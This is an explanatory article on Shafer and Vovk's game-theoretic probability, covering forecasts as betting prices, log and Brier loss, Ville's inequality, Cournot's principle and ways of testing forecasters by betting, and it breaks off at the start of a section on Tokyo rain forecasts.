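# Game-theoretic probability, Vovk's logarithmic loss, and combining forecasts as a fund

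## Probability forecasts as betting odds

Game-theoretic probability is an approach to the foundations of probability developed since the 1990s by Glenn Shafer, of Rutgers Business School, and Vladimir Vovk, of Royal Holloway, University of London. It starts from a game with three players, whereas the usual theory starts from a set of possible outcomes and attaches probabilities to them. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets at the odds they imply, and Reality produces the outcomes. If Skeptic grows rich without risking ruin, that counts as evidence against Forecaster. The approach is closely related to the logarithmic loss, a way of scoring forecasts, and the same arithmetic gives a method for combining several people's forecasts into one. The game, the scoring and the combining method all depend on treating a probability as the price of a bet.

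### A forecast as a price

Suppose Forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One way to give this number a definite meaning is to treat it as an offer to sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The unit can be a dollar, a penny or play money. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009), in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, define an event's probability this way, as the cost of a payoff that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

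This price determines several others. A ticket that pays 1 if the day stays dry must cost 0.30, because a person who holds both tickets receives 1 whatever the weather. If the dry ticket cost 0.25, anyone could buy the pair for 0.95 and gain 0.05 without risk. In general, a ticket that pays x if it rains and y otherwise costs 0.70x + 0.30y. Betting against rain needs no extra rule, because selling a rain ticket for 0.70 has the same result as buying a dry ticket for 0.30. Either bet gains 0.70 on a dry day and loses 0.30 on a wet one.

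Odds express the same price as a ratio of stakes. A 70% chance of rain corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, so a person betting on rain puts up 7 to win 3, and a person betting on a dry day puts up 3 to win 7. Including the stake, a winning bet of 1 returns 1/0.70, or about 1.43, on rain and 1/0.30, or about 3.33, on a dry day. Real bookmakers set prices that add up to more than 1 and keep the difference, a margin the theory leaves out.

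Prices for single days also combine into prices for longer periods. Suppose Forecaster gives 70% for rain on Tuesday and promises to give 60% for Wednesday if it rains on Tuesday. Then a ticket that pays 1 if it rains on both days costs 0.42. A buyer with 0.42 can stake all of it on rain on Tuesday, which turns it into 0.60 if it rains, and then stake the 0.60 on rain on Wednesday, which turns it into 1 if it rains again.

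In his 1654 letters to Pierre Fermat, Blaise Pascal calculated how to divide the prize when a game stops early. Suppose Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles, and Peter needs one more round to win while Paul needs two. Paul has an even chance of winning the next round, which would level the score and make his position worth 32 pistoles. If he lost it, he would get nothing. His position is therefore worth 16 pistoles, a quarter of the prize. Fermat got the same answer by counting the four equally likely results of two further rounds, only one of which gives Paul the prize.

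### Capital and its logarithm

Suppose Skeptic bets against the forecasts day after day. He starts with a capital of 1 and may never stake more than he has, so his capital cannot fall below 0. Shafer's example in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) is a doubter who bets against a weather forecaster. If the doubter turns one dollar into a thousand within a year or two, always betting at the forecaster's own prices, he has convincing evidence that the forecasts are poor. He bets only to make this point, so he need not care about the money.

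Each day Skeptic spends a share q of his capital on the rain ticket and the remaining 1 − q on the dry-day ticket. If Forecaster's probability of rain is p, rain multiplies his capital by q/p, and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If he would rather not risk his money, he can set q equal to p and get back exactly what he put in, whatever happens. Four days of such betting might go as follows.

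| Day | Forecaster's p | Skeptic's q | Outcome | Capital multiplies by | Capital afterwards | Natural log of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | rain | 1.286 | 1.286 | 0.251 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | rain | 1.500 | 1.929 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | dry | 2.000 | 3.857 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | dry | 0.400 | 1.543 | −0.916 |

Skeptic stakes his winnings again, so the daily multipliers multiply together, and a single bad day can undo several good ones. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The last column adds up to 0.434, the natural logarithm of 1.543.

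The logarithm can also be used to decide how much to bet. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives tips on baseball games over a noisy wire while he can still bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right nine times in ten. Staking everything on every tip gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per bet. But the first wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing, and his chance of surviving 50 bets is about half a percent. Kelly's gambler instead stakes the fixed share of his capital that maximizes its expected logarithm. Here that share is 80%, and in the long run his money grows by a factor of about 1.44 per bet.

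Kelly's reason for using the logarithm was that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not any theory about how much people value money. This argument assumes that the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly noted that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, his gains would add up rather than compound, and he should maximize the expected value of each bet.

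### Log loss and Brier loss

Most people who evaluate forecasts don't place bets. They use a loss function, a rule that turns a forecast p and an outcome y into a penalty, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower penalty is better. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, names two as the most standard in machine learning:

- The logarithmic loss, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. That makes it −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it fails.
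- The Brier loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (y − p)².

The 70% forecast therefore costs 0.357 under log loss if it rains and 1.204 if it stays dry. Under the Brier loss it costs 0.09 and 0.49. Bolder forecasts gain a little when they are right and lose a lot when they are wrong:

| Forecast of rain | Log loss, rain | Log loss, dry | Brier loss, rain | Brier loss, dry |
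|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The two scales are not comparable, so it helps to remember that a constant 50% forecast scores 0.693 under log loss and 0.25 under Brier loss. They differ most in the bottom row, where a forecaster who was certain of rain on a day that stayed dry has an infinite log loss but a Brier loss of only 1. In betting terms, a 100% forecast of rain means that tickets on a dry day cost nothing, so a bettor could take as many as he liked.

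Log loss measures betting results. On the first of Skeptic's four days, Forecaster's 70% had a log loss of 0.357, and Skeptic's 90%, scored as a forecast, would have had a log loss of 0.105. The difference, 0.251 when computed from unrounded values, is the logarithm of the factor by which Skeptic's capital grew, because ln(q/p) equals (−ln p) − (−ln q). Over all four days, Forecaster's log losses total 3.576 and Skeptic's total 3.142, and the difference is again 0.434. The Brier loss does not correspond exactly to capital in this way, and people who prefer it do so for other reasons.

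The Brier score came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), writing from the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, said that meteorologists had argued about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. His original score adds up a squared difference for every possible outcome, so for a rain-or-dry forecast it is twice the figures above. Some published Brier scores still follow that convention. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952.

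### Where the betting approach comes from

The standard foundation of probability is Andrei Kolmogorov's, published in 1933 in his *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. It takes a set of all possible outcomes, treats events as subsets of it, and gives each event a number, its measure, subject to a few axioms. This generalises Fermat's counting of cases, and it leaves open what the numbers mean. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, points out that the book spends only two pages on how the mathematics relates to experience. Those pages offer two links: in many repetitions an event's frequency will be close to its probability, and an event of very small probability will not occur on a single trial. The game-theoretic foundation generalises Pascal's method instead, and it needs only the prices that someone actually announces. In weather forecasting,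 for example, a measure on all sequences of days would include what the forecaster would have announced for Wednesday had Tuesday gone differently. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in the introduction to *Probability and Finance*, observe that forecasters who work from weather maps and experience never state such things, and the game does not require them to. The game-theoretic foundation relates to experience through the supposition that a bettor who avoids any risk of bankruptcy will not get very rich. In simple cases such as coin tossing, the two foundations give the same numbers.

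The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out the betting argument in his 1939 doctoral thesis. *The education of Jean André Ville* (Shafer, 2009) calls him the inventor of game-theoretic probability for this work. Ville was responding to Richard von Mises, who had defined probability as the limiting frequency of an event in a sequence of trials and required that no rule for picking out some of the trials in advance could change that frequency. Ville found sequences that meet this requirement but are plainly not random, such as those in which the frequency of heads approaches one half from one side only. A gambler can get rich betting on such a sequence if he can vary the size and direction of his bets, but may make no money if he can only choose which tosses to bet on.

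Ville replaced the selection rules with betting strategies. In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a translation of his 1955 account, he describes a player who starts with one unit and redistributes it before every toss. One of his strategies needs no prior opinion about the coin. After r heads in n tosses, the player puts the share (r + 1)/(n + 2) of his capital on heads and the rest on tails. If the forecast is 50% on every toss, he has 0.37 units after ten tosses with five heads, 2.07 with eight heads, and 93 with ten heads. He gets the same amounts if heads and tails are swapped.

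Ville also proved a general result, which Shafer (2007) summarises in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*. If a bettor who cannot go bankrupt multiplies his capital by 20, for example, this is equivalent to an event with probability 1/20 or less happening. Joseph Doob then took up Ville's idea of a martingale, the record of a gambler's capital in a fair game, and it became a central tool of the measure-theoretic tradition.

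Kelly's 1956 paper came from a different field, communication theory. Its main result is that the gambler's best rate of growth equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon defined it. A third line of work began in machine learning with Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990), in which a decision maker has a pool of strategies, one of which is supposed to perform well, but does not know which one. Vovk constructed a combined strategy whose total loss is not much bigger than that of any strategy in the pool, whatever happens. Bayes' rule is a special case of this construction.

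Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book used Ville's idea to rebuild the classical theorems of probability as statements about what Skeptic can achieve. Their second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), adds fifteen years of further research, including new methods of prediction and testing. Its first chapter, *Borel's Law of Large Numbers*, presents the law in terms of how Skeptic can profit if the average gap between outcomes and forecasts fails to shrink to zero. The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers* had reached 71 titles by September 2026. Shafer takes the historical argument furthest in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), where he describes probability theory as "a calculus of betting" at its core and complains that statisticians have increasingly taught it in ways that hide this.

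The most direct use of these ideas is to test a forecaster against a record of past forecasts and outcomes, by betting play money at the announced probabilities and seeing how far it grows. If the record covers two or more forecasters, we can compare them by treating their probabilities as bets against one another. Comparing them by scores requires choosing a loss function, and the choice matters because log loss and Brier loss can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. Under log loss, a combined forecast works like a fund that splits its money among the forecasters and lets each of them bet a share, which amounts to a weighted average of their probabilities. Some people prefer to average the logarithms of the odds instead.

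## Setting up the game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

### The rules

Skeptic starts with a capital K of 1. Each day, or each round if the events are not daily, the players move in this order:

1. Forecaster announces p, a probability between 0 and 1 that the event will happen.
2. Skeptic buys M tickets on the event at the price p. M can be a fraction, and a negative M means that he sells tickets.
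3. Reality announces y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it fails.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by M(y − p).

In the four-day example, Skeptic put a share q of his capital on rain and the rest on a dry day, which is equivalent to buying K(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) tickets. On day 1 he bought 0.952 tickets at 0.70 and gained 0.30 on each when it rained. On day 3 he thought Forecaster's 0.80 was too high, so he sold 2.41 tickets and gained 0.80 on each when the day stayed dry.

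Every player sees each move as it is made, so Skeptic knows p before he bets, and Reality knows both p and M before choosing y. Reality may therefore pick the outcome that hurts Skeptic. *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001) makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, so its theorems hold whether the outcomes come from a hostile opponent or from ordinary weather. One participant can also play more than one role. In the stock market, for example, the market acts as Forecaster when it sets the opening price and as Reality when it sets the closing price.

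Skeptic's capital K may never fall below zero, which limits how many tickets he can trade. If he buys M tickets, the worst outcome is y = 0, which costs him Mp, so he can buy at most K/p. If he sells, the worst outcome is y = 1, and he can sell at most K/(1 − p). With a capital of 1 and a forecast of 0.70, he can buy up to 1.43 tickets or sell up to 3.33.

Without this rule, getting rich would prove nothing. A gambler with unlimited credit who bets at even money can double his stake after every loss, so his first win recovers everything he has lost plus a profit. Checking Skeptic's capital only at the end would not help him. Shafer (2010) explains in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* that once Skeptic is in debt, Reality can keep him there by choosing y = 0 whenever he buys and y = 1 whenever he sells. A fixed credit limit would do no harm,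 since starting with 1 and borrowing up to 5 amounts to starting with 6.

### Forcing an event

Skeptic can *force* an event if he has a strategy that never lets his capital go negative, whatever the other players do, and that makes it grow without limit if the event fails. An event is any statement about the whole sequence of forecasts and outcomes. Forcing plays the role that "with probability one" plays in the usual theory. However, Skeptic may also get rich when the event happens. For example, if Forecaster gives rain a 50% chance every day and rainy and dry days alternate, the frequency of rain matches the forecasts, but Skeptic can double his money daily by betting on the pattern.

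The main example is the law of large numbers. The error of a forecast is y − p, so a 70% forecast has an error of 0.30 if it rains and −0.70 if it doesn't. Under this law, the average error tends to zero over time, so the proportion of rainy days approaches the average forecast. Shafer and Vovk prove that Skeptic can force this.

Suppose Skeptic suspects that the forecasts are too low. He chooses a small fraction ε and buys εK tickets every day, where K is his current capital. This multiplies his capital each day by 1 + ε(y − p). The error y − p is never below −1, so he loses at most a fraction ε of his capital in a day and cannot go bankrupt.

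To see how fast he gains, take logarithms and use the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds for t ≥ −1/2. (The difference between the two sides is zero at t = 0, falls before that point and rises after it.) The square of an error is at most 1, so after n days

ln K ≥ ε × (sum of the errors) − ε²n = εn × (average error − ε).

If the average error keeps returning to 2ε or more, then at those times ln K is at least ε²n, which grows without limit.

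For example, suppose Forecaster says 50% on each of 1,000 days, it rains on 600 of them, and Skeptic uses ε = 0.05. Each rainy day multiplies his capital by 1.025 and each dry day by 0.975, so he ends with about 109. The inequality is cruder and guarantees only about 12. If it had rained on exactly 500 days, he would have ended with 0.73. A larger ε would have earned more here, but a small one is enough for the proof.

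This strategy catches only average errors above 0.05. Skeptic can catch averages below −0.05 by selling εK tickets a day instead of buying them, but he would still miss smaller errors. He therefore divides his starting capital among infinitely many accounts, arranged in pairs with one account buying and the other selling. He gives half the capital to a pair that uses ε = 1/4, a quarter to a pair that uses 1/8, an eighth to a pair that uses 1/16, and so on. No account can go below zero, so the total cannot either. If the average error does not tend to zero, it must keep exceeding some fixed size in one direction. An account betting in that direction with a small enough ε then grows beyond any bound, though this takes longer if the account started with a small share of the money.

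Skeptic's capital under the strategy above might pass every level but keep falling back in between. To prevent this, he divides his money once more, putting a share of 1/2ᵏ in account k. He bets with each account using the whole strategy until its money has multiplied by at least 2ᵏ, then stops, leaving at least 1 in the account. If the strategy's capital is unbounded, he eventually stops betting with every account, so his total capital rises above any given level and stays there.

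Skeptic can also succeed with a single account. *Laws of probabilities in efficient markets* (Vovk, 2014) describes a strategy by Masayuki Kumon and Akimichi Takemura in which Skeptic each day buys a number of tickets equal to half his capital times the average error so far. His capital is then unbounded whenever the average error does not converge to zero.

None of these proofs depends on where the forecasts come from. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if the Democrat wins a US presidential election. Suppose we record the price on November 1 before every election. Then either a trader could become infinitely rich while risking only $1, or the average price will approach the proportion of elections that Democrats win. They admit that the example is highly idealized, because it assumes that the elections go on forever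 and that trading costs nothing. Skeptic can also force finer laws, including one for calibration that Shafer and colleagues state. If Forecaster gives probabilities of rain between, say, 30% and 40% on infinitely many days, then in the long run it will rain on 30% to 40% of those days.

### Upper probability and Ville's inequality

Nobody plays forever, so in practice we need a way to measure events on which Skeptic can make a good but finite gain. The *upper probability* of an event is the least starting capital with which Skeptic can guarantee that he has at least 1 if the event happens and that his capital never falls below zero. (Strictly, it is the infimum of such capitals, since there may be no least one.) The *lower probability* is 1 minus the upper probability that the event fails. Where the two agree, their common value is the event's probability.

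If Forecaster commits to his forecasts in advance, as he did for the two rainy days, the upper and lower probabilities both equal the ticket price, 0.42. If he commits to nothing, the upper probability is 1 and the lower is 0, because he might still announce anything. So we can learn nothing about the weather from the definition before Forecaster announces his forecasts, but we can use it to say how well they should fit the outcomes.

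For example, the upper probability that the average error over 10,000 days will be 0.1 or more in either direction is at most 0.01. Write S for the sum of the errors so far. Skeptic starts with 0.01 and buys 2S/1,000,000 tickets each day, which means selling when S is negative. His capital is then always at least

(S² + number of days left)/1,000,000.

This is true at the start, when S is 0 and there are 10,000 days left. Each day's error x changes S² by 2Sx + x². The payoff from Skeptic's bet covers the 2Sx, and the x² is at most 1, which is offset because the number of days left falls by 1. If the average error at the end is 0.1 in either direction, S is 1,000 or −1,000, so S² is a million and Skeptic has at least 1, which is 100 times his starting money. This is a finite form of the law of large numbers, comparable to the theorem Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713.

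Ville's inequality, which bounds the chance that a bettor's capital ever reaches a given level, follows from the same definition. Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 and follows a strategy that keeps his capital from going negative. The upper probability that he ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because he could start with 1/20, make the same bets at a twentieth of the size, and stop when he reaches 1.

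We can also derive the inequality from ordinary probability. Suppose the forecasts are right, so that p is each day's true chance of rain given everything that has happened so far. Skeptic's expected gain on M tickets is then p × M(1 − p) − (1 − p) × Mp, which is zero. If he stops betting once he reaches 20, his expected capital after any number of days is still 1. His capital is never negative, so if his chance of reaching 20 were more than 1/20, his expected capital would be more than 1. His chance is therefore at most 1/20, however long he plays. This limit depends on the ban on debt, because a bettor who can borrow may have a 99% chance of reaching 20 and a 1% chance of a loss large enough to bring his expected capital back down to 1.

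### From the mathematics to the world

Someone could accept all of this mathematics and still not doubt Forecaster when Skeptic's capital reaches 20. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, says that he and others have been careless in suggesting that Ville's inequality authorizes a way of testing, since "a theorem is never more than mathematics". We need a further principle to judge Forecaster by Skeptic's winnings.

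The older principle of this kind, stated in Kolmogorov's book, is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. It is called Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot. Bernoulli had already relied on it when he treated a very high probability as practical certainty. In 1843 Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. He went further than Bernoulli by claiming that probability theory bears on the world only through events of very small probability. Paul Lévy and Émile Borel took the same view in the twentieth century, and Borel called the principle "the only law of chance".

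The betting form of the principle is the assumption that a bettor will not multiply the capital he risks by a large factor. Ville's result makes the two forms equivalent wherever Forecaster gives a full set of probabilities. The betting form covers more cases because it still makes sense when Forecaster announces only a few prices.

People have objected to the principle on several grounds:

- **Improbable events happen all the time.** Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, yet some such sequence must occur. The English logician John Venn thought it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely thing "will not happen at all". The usual reply is that the principle applies only to an event that someone has specified beforehand. This condition is easy to forget, but a bettor cannot forget it, since he has to place his bet before the outcome. He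 can still mislead people by reporting only his successes. If a thousand people each buy one of the thousand tickets in a fair lottery, one of them will multiply his money by 1,000. Shafer's rule for several bets against the same forecaster is to divide the total final capital by the total initial capital, which in the lottery gives 1.

- **Nobody can say how small is small enough.** Borel proposed ignoring probabilities below one in a million on the human scale and below 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale, but these limits are conventions. With betting, we can report the final capital as a matter of degree, though anyone who has to accept or reject the forecasts must still draw a line somewhere.

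- **Perhaps the principle should say "rarely" and not "never".** According to Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, Maurice Fréchet, who gave the principle its name in 1949, preferred this weaker version. It leads only to the conclusion that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. To conclude anything about the record in front of us, we have to assume that what usually happens has happened this time, and this is the stronger version again.

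- **A single forecast of 40% has no testable meaning.** This is true, and the betting form does not change it. At 40%, the most that Skeptic can do in one day is multiply his capital by 2.5 if it rains or by 1.67 if it doesn't. Such forecasts become testable only in a long series.

Many British writers saw no need for such a principle, because they took probability to be either a degree of belief or a frequency. If probability is frequency, no principle is needed to connect the two. This is a disagreement about what probability means, and I doubt any theorem could settle it.

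### Does the game only restate the usual theory?

When each outcome is binary, the game and the usual theory give the same upper probabilities. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) proves this for every event of practical interest (technically, for all analytic sets). In the game, an event's upper probability is the least capital that Skeptic needs, as above. The usual theory uses forecasting systems, which are rules that fix a forecast for every possible history of outcomes. Each system determines an ordinary probability measure, and the event's measure-theoretic upper probability is the highest value that any of these measures gives it.

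Half of the proof is Ville's inequality. If Skeptic can start with 0.05 and reach 1 whenever the event happens, then no forecasting system can give the event a probability above 0.05. The other half is harder. For an event that is settled within a fixed number of days, Vovk works backward from the last day. At each point he finds the forecast that maximizes the capital Skeptic needs, and these forecasts form a forecasting system that gives the event the required probability. He then uses limiting arguments to extend the result to events that depend on infinitely many days.

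*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) explains the agreement with a second game. Gambler tries to reproduce a payoff, such as 1 if the event happens, by betting, and World chooses probabilities to make this expensive. The value of the game is the measure-theoretic upper probability if World moves first and the game-theoretic upper probability if Gambler does. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the measure-theoretic value cannot exceed the game-theoretic one, and the two are equal exactly when the order of moves makes no difference. In Pascal and Fermat's problem, Fermat's four equally likely cases are World's best choice, and Pascal's backward calculation gives Gambler's best bets.

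Frongillo proves that the order makes no difference in a broad class of games with finitely many rounds, even when each round has infinitely many possible outcomes. He can therefore turn many theorems of the usual theory into statements about betting. His proof shows that the strategies exist but does not construct them. He conjectures that a similar theorem holds for infinitely many rounds, which would cover the law of large numbers. He calls the paper a work in progress and warns that it probably contains mistakes.

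Even where the game and the measure give the same probabilities, the game also specifies a betting strategy. Two events can both have probability zero and yet require quite different strategies for betting against them, a difference that their probabilities don't show. Shafer and Vovk's law of large numbers also covers every sequence of outcomes, with no exceptional set of measure zero, since on each sequence either the average error tends to zero or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich.

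The game also needs no probabilities for things that nobody forecasts. Genetics, for example, gives probabilities for a child's genes once we know the parents, but none for who the parents will be. Measure theory can handle this by considering every probability measure that agrees with the genetics and leaves the parents unrestricted. Shafer and colleagues find this awkward, because we may not want to say that the choice of parents follows any probability law, even an unknown one. Frongillo thinks critics sometimes overstate the difference, since many standard theorems already hold for a whole set of measures. The fairer complaint is that the theorems don't make the set explicit.

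In a Bell experiment in quantum physics, two distant scientists each receive one of a pair of particles and choose between two measurements. Quantum mechanics gives odds for the results of each of the four possible pairs of measurements, but no single probability distribution over all four measurements can reproduce those odds. Any such distribution would limit a certain combination of correlations to 2, and the quantum odds make it 2√2, or about 2.83. Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026), in *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, analyze this as a betting game in which the scientists need odds only for the pair they actually measure, while Nature has to fix the results of all four measurements in each round. The scientists keep one account that bets on departures from the quantum odds and another that bets on a link between Nature's choices and their own.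 The main theorem is that the scientists can make at least one account grow without limit.

Shafer and colleagues concede that the game adds little to some inherently measure-theoretic subjects, such as ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of systems that evolve over time.

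## Choosing the bets and reading the result

To test a single forecaster, Skeptic needs his own probability q each day. His final capital then measures how much better his probabilities did than Forecaster's.

### From a rival probability to a bet

The number of tickets follows from the multipliers, q/p for rain and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for a dry day. If Skeptic has a capital of K and buys M tickets at the price p, he has K + M(1 − p) after rain. Setting this equal to Kq/p and solving for M gives

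M = K(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

On a dry day he has K − Mp = K(1 − q)/(1 − p), so the same number of tickets produces both results.

The rule also works backward. If Skeptic buys M tickets on a hunch, he makes the same bet as someone who follows the rule with q = p + Mp(1 − p)/K as their probability of rain. If he can afford the bet, q lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when he buys as many tickets as he can and 0 when he sells as many as he can. We can therefore score every affordable bet as a rival forecast.

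As in the four-day example, each day adds Forecaster's log loss minus Skeptic's to the logarithm of his capital, so

ln(capital) = Forecaster's total log loss − Skeptic's total log loss.

This identity holds for any forecasts, any rival probabilities and any weather. Skeptic ends with more than he started with exactly when his probabilities have the lower total log loss, and a capital of 20 means his total is lower by ln 20, or about 3.00. Capital is also a likelihood ratio, the probability that Skeptic's forecasts gave to the whole sequence of outcomes divided by the probability that Forecaster's gave to it.

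For example, suppose Forecaster says 50% on each of ten days, Skeptic says 60%, and it rains on eight of them. Each day Skeptic spends 20% of his capital on rain tickets, so rain multiplies his capital by 1.2 and a dry day by 0.8. He ends with 1.2⁸ × 0.8², or about 2.75, times his starting capital, whatever order the rainy days come in. Forecaster's log losses total 6.931 and Skeptic's total 5.919. The difference, 1.012, is the logarithm of 2.75.

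Multiplying one's money by 2.75 over ten days, eight of them rainy, is weak evidence against a 50% forecaster. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

### How fast the capital grows

The same number of tickets follows from Kelly's argument for maximizing the expected logarithm of capital. If Skeptic buys ν tickets per unit of capital and believes q, the expected logarithm of his multiplier is

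q ln(1 + ν(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(1 − νp).

Kumon, Li and colleagues (2012) differentiate this in *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* and find a single maximum at ν = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), which is the rule above. So to make his money grow as fast as possible, Skeptic should bet on what he believes.

At the maximum, the expected logarithm is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

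This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If it really rains on 60% of days and Forecaster keeps saying 50%, a Skeptic who bets on 60% gains about 0.020 a day in log capital on average. His log capital must reach 3.00 for his capital to reach 20, which takes about 149 days at that rate.

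Luck matters a great deal over such a period. After 149 days, his log capital typically deviates from its average by about 2.4, so a capital of 2 or 200 would be unremarkable. Larger errors show up much faster. If it rains on 80% of days and Skeptic forecasts 80%, the same calculation gives 16 days.

Skeptic's probability q may also be wrong. If the true frequency is r, his log capital grows on average by D(r, p) − D(r, q) a day, so he gains on average when q is closer to r than Forecaster's p is, as measured by the divergence D. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) proves a formula of this form for a bettor who tests whether a computer simulation matches reality. The table shows the results when Forecaster says 50% and the true frequency is 60%.

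| Skeptic's q | Average daily gain in log capital | Days to reach 20 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0150 | 199 |
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 149 |
| 0.65 | 0.0147 | 203 |
| 0.70 | −0.0024 | never |

Skeptic does almost as well with 65% as with 55%, but at 70% he slowly loses money even though he is right that Forecaster's probabilities are too low.

### Betting without a rival probability

Skeptic often suspects that the forecasts are off but doesn't know by how much. He can divide his starting money among many accounts, each betting with its own fixed q, without moving money between them afterward. If he spreads the money evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1 and Forecaster always says 50%, his bets are the same as in Ville's coin-tossing strategy, which multiplies the starting money by 2.07 after eight rainy days in ten. The more successful accounts hold more of the money, so the overall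 stake shifts toward their values of q.

The best single account, the one with q = 0.8, has 6.87 after the same ten days, but Skeptic could not have known to choose it. The gap between the logarithm of the best account and the logarithm of the average of all the accounts, here 1.20, is called the regret. After n days it is at most ln(n + 1). If it rains on k of the n days, and C is the number of ways to place k rainy days among n, the average of all the accounts is 2ⁿ/((n + 1)C). Under an account's probability q, the probability of exactly k rainy days is C × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This cannot be more than 1, so the account holds at most 2ⁿ/C, which is n + 1 times the average.

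The bound is 5.9 after a year and 8.2 after ten years. Because it grows so slowly, Skeptic's capital grows at the same daily rate in the long run as if he had known the right q. In the short run it grows noticeably more slowly. If it rains on 60% of days and Forecaster says 50%, the evenly spread money takes about 280 days to reach 20 instead of 149. Skeptic can do better if he suspects an error of about ten points, even if he doesn't know its direction. He can put half his money on q = 0.4 and half on q = 0.6, which leaves him at most ln 2 behind in log capital, or about 34 extra days. In general, if an account starts with a share s of the money, the log of the total capital is never more than ln(1/s) below what it would have been with all the money in that account.

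Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, study a forecaster who keeps stating the same average for a quantity between 0 and 1, which includes rain as 0 or 1. They show that spreading the starting money evenly over all the fixed bets has regret of at least about half of ln V, where V is the sum of the squared errors, even if the forecasts are sound. With sound forecasts, the best bet in hindsight shrinks toward zero as the record lengthens, so they give more of the starting money to very small bets while leaving some for every possible bet. On any record where V grows without limit but Skeptic's capital does not, the regret eventually falls to about ln ln V. On every other record it stays of order ln n, and the growth rate remains the best possible. After 10,000 forecasts of 50%, half of ln V is 3.9 and ln ln V is 2.1. However, their bounds for finite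 records include constants that can add up to more than 10 for such forecasts, so they guarantee lower regret only on very long records.

A forecaster may claim less than a single probability, for example only that each day has the same chance of rain and that this chance is at most 50%. Skeptic then has to bet against every probability the claim allows and count only the smallest of the resulting capitals. If it rains on 60% of days, we would expect his growth rate to be the divergence from 60% to the nearest allowed value, 50%, which is again 0.020. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that he can never do better than this, and that he can achieve it if the set of allowed distributions is compact, which here means only that it includes its end points. They also give an example of a set for which the divergence is positive but no bettor can make his capital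 grow exponentially, and they find the best possible rate in general.

Kelly's stake suits a test with no fixed end. It never risks the whole capital unless q is 0 or 1. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) gives it as a share of capital, (q − p)/(1 − p), for trials that compare a treatment's success rate with a fixed benchmark. If the number of observations is known in advance, other stakes do better. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) make the stake depend on the capital's distance from its target and the time remaining, so a bettor who is behind with few days left bets boldly. They use this method to estimate an average by betting against every candidate value and keeping those that the bettor fails to refute. With independent observations, the width of the resulting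 interval approaches that of the central limit theorem's interval, which earlier betting methods did not achieve. For 1,000 days with rain on 60% of them, the central limit theorem gives a width of about six percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Testing Tokyo's rain forecasts

Kumon and colleagues applied a spread of bets to the Japan Meteorological Agency's forecasts for the Tokyo area from 2009 to 2011. They took the probability of rain, which the agency announces in steps of 10%, from the morning edition of the *Mainichi Daily News*. They counted a day as rainy if a weather website recorded rain at 9:00 or at 15:00.

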